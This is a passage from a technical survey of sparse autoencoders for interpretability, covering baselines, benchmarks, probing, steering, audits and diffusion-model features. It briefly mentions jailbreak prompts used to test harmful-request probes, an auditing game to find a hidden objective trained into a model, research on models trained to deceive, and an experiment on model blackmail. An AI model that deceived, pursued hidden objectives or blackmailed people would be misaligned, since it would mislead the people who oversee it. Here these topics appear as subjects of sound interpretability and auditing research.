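Engels and colleagues recovered the circle by grouping features with similar directions, reconstructing the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotting the results. They found days and months arranged in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B provide evidence that these models use the circles for calculations such as working out which day is two days after Saturday.

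It is less clear that models use the positions between the days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took 16-token excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and replaced that weekday with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven representations together instead of moving any of them around the circle. So in ordinary text, the circle may be closer to seven separate points than to a continuous scale. Seven weekday features would describe those points well, but a researcher reading them one at a time would miss the circular order that the calculations seem to rely on.

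### What SAEs leave unexplained

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise, but the "make sure" example shows that it can also contain concepts that a larger dictionary would represent. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and others that part of the error cannot be decomposed linearly. If so, enlarging the dictionary may never account for all of it.

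In their spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues kept the part of the model's activations that no feature describes so that the model would behave normally. Some of the information behind its output may therefore be in that part.

### Recovering a known dictionary

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, if it has one, so theorists study simpler cases. Klindt and colleagues argue that sparse coding can in principle recover concepts stored in superposition. But a 2026 research agenda by Lionel Levine includes a proof about two concepts, one of which occurs only with the other. It shows that if the activations are chosen optimally for every input, the best dictionary has one direction for the general concept and one for the two combined. This is the same solution as s and (s + w)/√2 above. Better optimisation would therefore produce absorption for such concepts.

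*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested a larger case that Levine had proposed, with 256 concepts in 64 dimensions. When the concepts were independent, about eight were active at once. None of 200 ReLU SAEs, or of 3,300 more trained with a faster method, recovered the full dictionary or merged two concepts in the way the proof predicts. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but the closest SAE direction to a typical concept had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7.

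This is a clear reason not to treat low reconstruction error as proof of recovery. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in practice, because these ones were barely sparse. In the 200 main runs, an average input activated roughly 75 to 120 features, counting even tiny activations. That is more than the number of dimensions, so accurate reconstruction was easy. Researchers would normally reject SAEs with such a high L0. Plascencia also tested only ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and notes that the proof concerns ideal activations for two concepts, whereas a real SAE must compute activations for many concepts with a simple encoder.

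### Hierarchical dictionaries

The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but they don't guarantee that features cover everything their labels suggest, as sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues showed. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges the features themselves in a hierarchy. According to Plascencia, it accepts a general feature as the parent of a specific one only if the general feature is active whenever the specific one is and a condition based on reconstruction also holds. The second condition is needed because a feature active on nearly every token would meet the first for any specific feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses units that cover several dimensions, which could suit circular concepts better.

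These designs address particular faults, but researchers still have to choose how many features to use and how general they should be. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever works best for the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing the activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

### When a dictionary need not be unique

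If a feature tracks references to the Golden Gate Bridge and steering it has the expected effect, it is useful even if another dictionary divides the concept differently. A claim that something is absent is much harder to support. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features could help verify that a model will never lie. Failing to find a deception feature in one dictionary would not verify this, since a different seed or a larger dictionary might reveal one.

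Training several dictionaries makes such a search more thorough, but combining them requires deciding whether to keep features that rarely recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and its features were more reproducible. This method suits research that needs consistent units, but it would tend to discard unusual yet meaningful features, such as the one for countries in Supreme Court citations. Someone looking for a rare behaviour would have more reason to keep them.

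## Comparing sparse autoencoders with random and simpler baselines

An SAE can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with what the language model learned. Text has patterns of its own, and in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck. To interpret a score, researchers need to know what some other method would get on the same test. The comparison they need depends on the claim:

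| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The features reflect something the language model learned | An SAE trained on the same model with random weights |
| SAEs find the directions that make up their data | Artificial data with known directions |
| Training the SAE is what makes its features good | An SAE with some of its own weights left random |
| SAEs are the best tool for a task | Simpler methods for the same task |

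### Untrained language models

When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer, the median automated score rose. Most features of the shuffled model were active on a single token, which makes them easy to describe and probably explains the higher score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the same comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of each trained model and three random versions of it. The first version replaced the entries of every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The second kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything else. The third used Pythia's weights from before training.

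For each SAE, 100 features were labelled and the labels were scored by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

They also ran a control that they expected to fail, giving the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that "cat" never had the same embedding twice. Scores fell to about the level of guessing. This suggests that the scores depend on each occurrence of a token starting from the same vector, as it does in both the random and the trained models. If the random layers preserve enough of that vector, an SAE can learn a feature for the token. Heap and colleagues show in a small simulation that a random network can preserve sparse structure in its input, but they don't claim to have found the mechanism in Pythia.

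The trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens each feature responded to. Heap and colleagues took the examples that most strongly activate a feature and calculated an entropy,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

where each p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on one token. A feature active only on "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise. High entropy is not enough to show that a feature is abstract, though, because the control with inconsistent embeddings also had high entropy.

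Heap and colleagues cite the experiment by Bricken and colleagues as a case in which automated scores separated trained from random models. The higher median for the shuffled model is hard to reconcile with that. More importantly, though, both studies found that random models yield simple features. A feature labeled "the word 'cat'" can get a perfect automated score, and a feature for something as abstract as software backdoors doesn't score higher for being abstract.

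Some interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the scoring procedure explained part of it, according to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Other tests distinguish trained from random models more clearly. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the record of a game as concepts are in text. Reproducibility also helps distinguish the models, since very few features recurred in every run when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2.

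So a high automated score is not evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The steering and ablation experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet are less exposed to this problem because they changed specific answers of a trained model, and a model with random weights gives no sensible answers to change.

### Recovering known directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs find the right directions, using artificial activation vectors with 100 entries. Each vector was a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a random set of 3,200. The researchers trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so a perfect dictionary was possible.

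In the more realistic version of the test, the most common directions were present in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all of those directions recovered by the other three were among the most common.

An SAE can miss so much and still reconstruct well partly because some directions occur far more often than others. With this distribution, the most common 9% account for about 59% of all occurrences, so learning these and approximating the rest is enough for a good reconstruction.

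In the other version, all directions were equally common, so this shortcut was not available. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK feature. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it strictly limits the number of active features for every vector, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

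The artificial data differ from a language model's activations in two ways. Their directions occur independently, and Korznikov and colleagues expect that adding realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. But the data are also unusually dense. With 20 active features for 100 dimensions, an SAE has a lot of freedom to approximate a vector with the wrong directions. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had 160 active features for 2,304 dimensions, a ratio of 7% instead of 20%.

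Results were better, though still far from perfect, on a second artificial dataset, SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 known directions, many arranged in hierarchies. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on it with the recommended settings. When he paired each SAE's features with true directions, the average cosine similarity was between 0.56 and 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues used the settings from their own experiment and averaged differently. At an L0 of 20, they found 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three.

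These experiments, and the failures described earlier on the Sparse Transformer and Levine's 256 concepts, show that high explained variance doesn't prove an SAE has found the right dictionary. They don't show how much of a real model's dictionary SAEs miss. TopK's advantage, for example, disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues moved to Gemma's activations.

### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that were not free to learn everything:

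- In the Frozen Decoder, each feature keeps the random direction it started with. The encoder still learns when the feature should be active.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder weights stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

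They trained all of these on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features each. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

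For probing, the researchers choose the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then train a classifier on that feature alone. Guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they take the features active on "Tokyo" and transfer some of their activations to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

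According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, no single baseline did this well on all three. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, which was much worse at editing, and the editing score comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which was worse at probing.

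It also matters which part of the SAE is random, because interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so good scores with a frozen decoder are not very surprising. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter control for these two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained features averaged 0.90. Its probing accuracy was 0.08 lower. Even so, 30% is a lot for features with random encoder weights, so a few convincing examples could easily mislead someone.

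The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its starting directions having a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can move a long way towards a concept without breaking the rule. If r is the starting direction and c is a perpendicular direction for the concept, both of length 1, then

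d = 0.8r + 0.6c

also has length 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with r and 0.6 with c. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance, and the SAE has to learn it. When the researchers raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible resemblance to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With the directions completely frozen, it was 0.55.

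The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is close to the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get, averaging 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others. By this standard, it hardly edits at all. In a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51, and in Llama 3 8B they scored about 0.53. The trained SAEs barely succeed in these two cases, so it means little that the baselines come close to them.

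Across both models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore improves SAEs on these tests, though often by less than one would hope. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. They recommend training the three baselines alongside every new design and reporting the difference in scores on each test.

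### Noise in the benchmarks

A small gap between a trained SAE and a baseline could mean that the SAE learned little or that the test is too crude to detect what it learned. Chanin examined this for SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs. He evaluated one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed, and calculated how far apart two scores must be to be distinguishable with a single run each.

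| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the version of probing with five datasets. The gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder is below the threshold for that test, while the gap of 0.08 for the Frozen Encoder is well above it. The thresholds are only a rough guide, because they don't account for differences between training runs and because Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs. Differences between training runs are much larger for causal editing, with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 for the trained and Soft-Frozen SAEs, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.73 is not significant.

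Chanin also used the SynthSAEBench data to check whether SAEs with better scores recover the known directions better. Those with higher probing accuracy generally did. With one feature per probe, the rank correlation was 0.70 for concepts that corresponded to a single direction. But probing accuracy stopped improving long before recovery was perfect. With 16 features per probe, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on these concepts, although their dictionaries differed considerably in quality.

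Two other tests in SAEBench did much worse. Spurious correlation removal measures whether ablating features removes a bias from a classifier, and a perfect dictionary scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether ablating features damages one classifier without damaging related ones. In its common settings, scores fell as SAEs received more training. Chanin recommends against using either test.

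He could not check automated interpretability or causal editing in this way, because they need real text or a real language model. He also could not find a test that reliably ranked closely related designs. When he compared four Matryoshka SAEs, a different one scored best for each training seed on many of the tests.

### Detecting known concepts

Practical tasks avoid the problem of unknown directions because researchers can measure success without knowing how the model represents anything. If an SAE separates a model's activations into concepts, a classifier trained on a few SAE features might need less data than one trained on the raw activations, and might be harder to mislead.

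In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activation vectors for the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then used logistic regression to predict the answer from a weighted sum of those features. The competing probes applied either logistic regression or one of four other standard methods to the original activation vectors.

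The researchers simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that scores best on validation data, and applies it to test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the methods. This is a fair way to measure what SAEs add, because adding a method can make the test result worse if that method scores best on validation data by luck.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result became slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit there, so they also tried four harder conditions:

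- as few as two training examples
- one class making up as little as 5% of the examples
- wrong labels on up to half of the training data
- test data that differed systematically from the training data

In the first two conditions, adding SAE probes did not improve results on average. When labels were wrong, the validation data were unreliable too, so the researchers compared one type of SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. In the same direct comparison on eight tasks with altered test data, logistic regression did better overall.

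One altered task was to recognise the phrase "living room" after a change of language. The SAE had a feature for mentions of living rooms, but the probe also used less relevant ones, including a feature for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature with the most relevant label improved the result slightly. On a task about politicians, the probe needed all eight of its features, so irrelevant features don't explain every failure.

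A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a single safety problem. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) describes probes for detecting harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions that try to get round a model's refusals. Others contained additions that made a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking only how many words it contained. The team held out some additions of both kinds for a final test set of 3,850 prompts, so that the probes were tested on additions absent from their training data.

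They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe scored over 0.999 even on the new tricks. Probes on a single SAE feature did worse. Probes on five or more features did almost as well as the linear probe, but their performance dropped more on the new tricks, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

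The team wondered whether the SAEs failed because they had not been trained on chat replies. Further training on such replies improved the results but did not close the gap. The reconstructions were also missing some information. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstructed activations had an AUC about 0.05 lower on the new tricks.

Smith and colleagues give two possible explanations. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model has. Alternatively, harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, in which case the linear probe combines many other concepts. Feature absorption, which leaves gaps in general features, could contribute to the first. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but someone who wants to detect harmful requests would choose the linear probe in either case.

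### What a probing test measures

In the comments on the post, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment really tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs. He saw only weak reasons to expect that they would. Even if an SAE divided the activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he argued, a probe on a few of its features might generalise no better than an ordinary probe.

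He thinks a fairer test would have a person read the features' labels and decide which features the classifier may use. This would use the labels, which are the one thing SAE features offer that raw activations don't. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of this test in their pruning experiment, using a language model instead of a person, with mixed results.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with a result close to the linear probe's, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues partly concede Marks's point in their post, writing that they are no longer sure even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data.

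Marks's objection is strongest against treating the result as evidence about whether features correspond to real concepts. It gives little support to the claim that SAEs are a good way to detect something already known. Smith and colleagues note one study in which SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biological misuse, because they could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues matched this kind of result with a better probe that did not use an SAE.

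### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering a model, which here means making it include a given concept in its answers. Prompting worked best, and SAEs did worse than several simple methods. One of these is difference in means, which subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it and uses the result as a direction. Difference in means was also among the best methods for detecting concepts in text, a task on which SAEs were not competitive.

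In the steering test, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the text is fluent, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it includes the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. Steering that inserts the concept but ruins the answer therefore gets a low score.

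Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that part of the problem was that *AxBench* used existing automated labels for the features and a single steering strength for all of them. They instead looked for features whose activity matched user-added tags, such as "baseball", on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each subject area, they kept at most the 50 best matches, and they chose a strength for each feature separately.

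With these changes, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B scored about the same in several subject areas as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of additional weights. Prompting remained better overall. SAEs nearly matched it on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining difference came from fluency and following instructions. The paper describes steering as a form of "controlled damage" that is less useful in products than in research.

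The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used other concepts, and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier. They also left out every tag for which the SAE has no good feature.

Their results support the claim that a feature with an accurate label usually has the effect its label suggests. They originally filtered out features that had little influence on the model's output, but steering worked almost as well without this filter. So matching a feature's activity to human tags was enough to find features that cause the model to write about the tagged subject. But putting a sentence in the prompt still steers the model better than using SAE features.

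### Discovery and model audits

Probing and steering both start from a concept that someone has already chosen. A common defence of SAEs is that their main use is to find concepts nobody thought to look for. An ordinary probe can't do this, since it needs labelled examples of the concept. The DeepMind team member who replied to Marks said that most of the impressive applications of SAEs involved finding such unanticipated concepts.

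One example comes from his own team's experiment, in which Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. One of the SAE features that best separated the two seemed to be a feature for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes. The correction helped the linear probe as well as the SAE probes, so the final scores don't reflect the SAE's role in finding the problem.

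The defence still needs a baseline, because other methods can make discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts from a large general collection that activated it most. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams had to uncover an objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. SAEs were useful for this, but Marks acknowledges that a semantic search of the training data, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, also worked well. The search's success shows only that the task was easier than it had seemed, and an SAE might still help an outside auditor who has no access to the training data.

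Anthropic's 2026 experiment on desperation and blackmail, described earlier, is good evidence that a feature can influence the behaviour under investigation. To show that an audit needs an SAE, researchers would also have to compare such features with directions from simpler methods, such as difference in means.

Marks puts more weight on a third use, in which people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolate it. In work he took part in, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. The researchers found and removed the gender-related features without using any examples labelled by gender. Simply deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that this task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects the approach to help with harder cases, such as separating a model's own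 view of the correct answer from its view of what a person believes is correct. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common, because people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of the harmful-intent test. Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and known faults of SAEs such as low sensitivity. They concluded that a little more work on SAEs was unlikely to make models broadly understandable, and turned to other topics, including models deliberately trained to deceive. They still considered SAEs useful for investigating unexplained behaviour and did not recommend that everyone stop working on them. Nine months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2.

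How much these results should change someone's view depends on what they wanted from SAEs. Some researchers hoped for a complete and accurate list of what a model represents, which they could search for dangerous concepts. Marks accepts that these researchers should change their views a lot. He had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and the controls largely fit that view. Trained features do better than random ones on most tests, and some have specific effects on the output. They can also suggest explanations that a researcher would not have thought of, but these then need testing by other means.

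## Finding features inside image diffusion models

An image diffusion model has an activation vector at every layer and position, so researchers can train an SAE on these vectors with almost the same code as for a language model. But they face several choices that hardly arise with text. They have to choose which of several dissimilar blocks to use, whether to record what that block adds or the running total, and how to treat positions in a picture. Since the network runs many times for each image, they also have to choose which denoising steps to train on.

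### Which block, and what to record from it

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, studied SDXL Turbo, a version of the open text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its denoising network is a U-Net with 11 blocks in which image positions draw on the prompt, and each block contains several transformer layers. The researchers removed the contribution of one block at a time and looked at how the images for five prompts changed. They kept the four blocks that seemed to matter most:

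- down.2.1 is in the half of the U-Net that shrinks the array. Removing it changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects.
- mid.0 is in the middle. Removing it had subtle effects that they found hard to describe.
- up.0.0 is at the start of the half that enlarges the array again. It seems to add local details.
- up.0.1 comes next and seems to add most of the colours and textures.

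Each block adds an update to the vectors it receives, as the layers of a language model do with the residual stream. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on this update because they wanted to know what each block does. The block's output also contains what earlier blocks added, so a feature found there could come from any of them. This choice affects which features a researcher finds but not where steering acts, because adding a direction to the update changes the output in the same way as adding it to the output directly.

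In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) used the running total, or residual stream, instead. They worked on Flux 1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters that can generate an image in one step. Most of their experiments use the residual stream about halfway through the model. At first, more than 99% of the SAE's features were dead, even with the additional loss Gao and colleagues had introduced to prevent this, but the SAE still explained over 60% of the variance.

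This happened because most of the variance in Flux's residual stream lies along a few dozen directions. Suppose a vector has 100 uncorrelated entries, one with a variance of 100 and the others with a variance of 0.1 each. An SAE that reconstructs only the first entry already explains 91% of the variance, so learning features for the rest would lower the training loss only a little more. Shabalin and colleagues addressed this by whitening the activations, which means rotating them so that the entries are uncorrelated and then scaling every entry to the same variance. In the example, each entry would then account for 1% of the variance. With whitening, fewer than 30% of the features were dead. Scaling without the rotation worked about as well.

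They consider such a lopsided distribution unusual for a text model, and they don't know what the dominant directions represent. Their suggestions include the noise in the image and the position within it. Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on Flux Schnell, using the update of one layer, but the two studies differ in too many other settings to show whether training on updates avoids the problem.

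### Which denoising steps

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from SDXL Turbo while it generated images in a single step, so they did not have to account for multiple steps during training. Each position had one activation vector per block, as a token does in a language model. They then tested whether the SAEs still worked when generation took more steps. The explained variance stayed high throughout a four-step process and throughout the 20 steps of the original SDXL, which has different weights. After the first few steps, mostly the same features were active from one step to the next.

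In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for different generation steps to study how features change. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 50 steps and recorded the updates of three blocks (the bottleneck and one on either side) at the beginning, middle and end. Separate SAEs can adapt to each stage, but their features don't automatically correspond. To follow a concept such as a cartoon style across stages, they had to look for the features with the most similar labels in the other SAEs.

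Other studies fall between these two approaches. Earlier SAEs for diffusion models, including those in *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024), cover either one step or all steps equally. TIDE (2026) shares one dictionary across all steps but also gives its encoder the current step as input. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) joins the activation vectors from several steps and trains one SAE on the combined vectors, so each feature describes how activations change over those steps.

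The table summarises the main experiments. ITDA, which appears in the third row, is a dictionary made of recorded activation vectors.

| Study | Model | Training data | Features per dictionary | Labels | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | 1.5 million prompts, one step | 5,120 | GPT-4o, for one block | Neurons, principal components, raw activations |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 200,000 prompts, three of 50 steps | 5,120 | Overlap with outlined objects | Chance |
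| Shabalin and colleagues | Flux 1 Schnell | 30 million vectors, one step | About 64,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Neurons, ITDA |
| Yeung and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50,000 images, six of 50 steps | 3,840 | Inspection of images | Other trained dictionaries, raw activations |

All four studies use TopK or BatchTopK SAEs. The SAEs in the first two have four times as many features as the activation vector has entries, which is modest compared with the dictionaries for large language models. Explained variance depends strongly on the block and the step. With k = 10, it ranged from 59% to 74% across the four blocks of SDXL Turbo. In the block after the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.4, with the prompt and k = 20, it was 65% at the first step and 53% at the last.

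### Features as maps over the image

All four blocks of SDXL Turbo hold a grid of 16 by 16 positions. Surkov and colleagues train one SAE per block and apply it to each position separately, so the 1.5 million images provide 384 million activation vectors per block. A feature has one activation at each position, and researchers can enlarge this grid of activations and lay it over the finished image as a heat map. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

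A map of where a feature is active in an image gives more direct evidence of what the feature responds to than a highlighted token in a text. When the prompt asked for a film-like picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, one of the most active features in down.2.1 covered the tuxedo, and others covered the people or the strings of lights in the background. Subtracting these features removed or changed what their maps had highlighted. The most active features in up.0.1 were harder to relate to words in the prompt. They included ones for shadows, illumination and the texture of animal hair.

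The map shows where a feature is active, but the cause may be elsewhere in the image, because attention lets every position draw on every other. To find the images that most activate a feature, researchers have to reduce each map to one number, and both Surkov and colleagues and Tinaz and colleagues use the average over all positions. This favours images where the feature is active over a large area. An activation of 8 at four of the 256 positions gives an average of 0.125, while an activation of only 1 at 64 positions gives 0.25. A feature for buttons may therefore appear to respond most strongly to close-ups of clothing.

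Some features track position. Tinaz and colleagues found features that are active only at particular corners or edges, whatever the image shows. They suspect these are artefacts, because a TopK SAE must always use k features and may use these to lower the error when it doesn't have enough meaningful ones. But SDXL Turbo does represent position. Surkov and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a position from the activation vector entering each block, and the probes were right at least 95% of the time. These layers have no separate input for position, so the network must compute it. A feature for the left edge of an image could therefore be an artefact or reflect information the model uses, and we can't tell which from its activation map alone.

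### Labels from models that process images

Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the features of down.2.1. For each feature, they gave it five images in which the feature was inactive, a series with gradually increasing activation, and the five images with the highest average activation. They also included copies of the activating images with the inactive regions faded or hidden. The labels include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles", but also the vaguer "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The researchers found GPT-4o's labels unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects.

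Tinaz and colleagues objected that such models make mistakes about counts and spatial relations, and that labelling is too expensive to use more than a few dozen images per feature. They generated images for 40,000 prompts and used a series of vision models to name the objects and outline each one. They then compared these outlines with the features' maps, using the intersection over union (IoU):

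IoU = positions in both the outline and the map / positions in either

If a dog covers 40 positions, a feature is active at 50, and 32 of these overlap, the IoU is 32 / (40 + 50 − 32), or about 0.55, which is above the 0.5 threshold for labelling the feature "dog". Activity outside the object lowers the IoU, as does missing part of the object. But the IoU measures overlap only within images, so a feature labelled "dog" could still be inactive on many other dogs.

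A feature can also have several labels. One is labelled field, pasture, football field, lawn and golf course, which a person might summarise as grass. The method can't label a style, because a style has no outline. Tinaz and colleagues had to look at the images themselves to find features for a cartoon look, beach scenes and paintings.

For Flux, Shabalin and colleagues marked each feature's activations in blue on the images that activate it most. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that accepts images, describe the common pattern and then rate, one image at a time, how well the description fitted the blue areas. They instructed it to give vague descriptions low ratings. But the test uses strongly activating images, so it gives little information about weaker activations and none about images that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

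SAE features scored higher than MLP neurons on average, though a few neurons had exceptionally high scores. ITDA (inference-time decomposition of activations) features scored about as high as SAE features, and at similar dictionary sizes, ITDA reconstructed the activations better than the SAE did. ITDA builds its dictionary from recorded activation vectors instead of learning an encoder and directions. It goes through the vectors and adds one to the dictionary whenever the existing entries can't reconstruct it well enough. To decompose a new vector, it searches for a few dictionary entries whose weighted sum comes close to that vector.

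When the researchers looked at the images, they noticed a difference that the scores didn't reflect. ITDA features mostly responded to colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often responded to objects such as hats and faces. Both are easy to describe, but SAE features would be more useful for putting a hat on a person in the image.

### Specificity, sensitivity and editing in SDXL Turbo

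Surkov and colleagues measured specificity without relying on labels by checking whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other. For each feature, they took ten random images from the 5% that activate it most and measured their average similarity with CLIP, a model that maps matching images and text to nearby vectors. In down.2.1, SAE features scored 0.76, neurons 0.65 and principal components between 0.58 and 0.66. Pairs of unrelated images scored 0.57, and images from the same prompt 0.89. In the other three blocks, the SAE's advantage over neurons was smaller, between 0.03 and 0.07.

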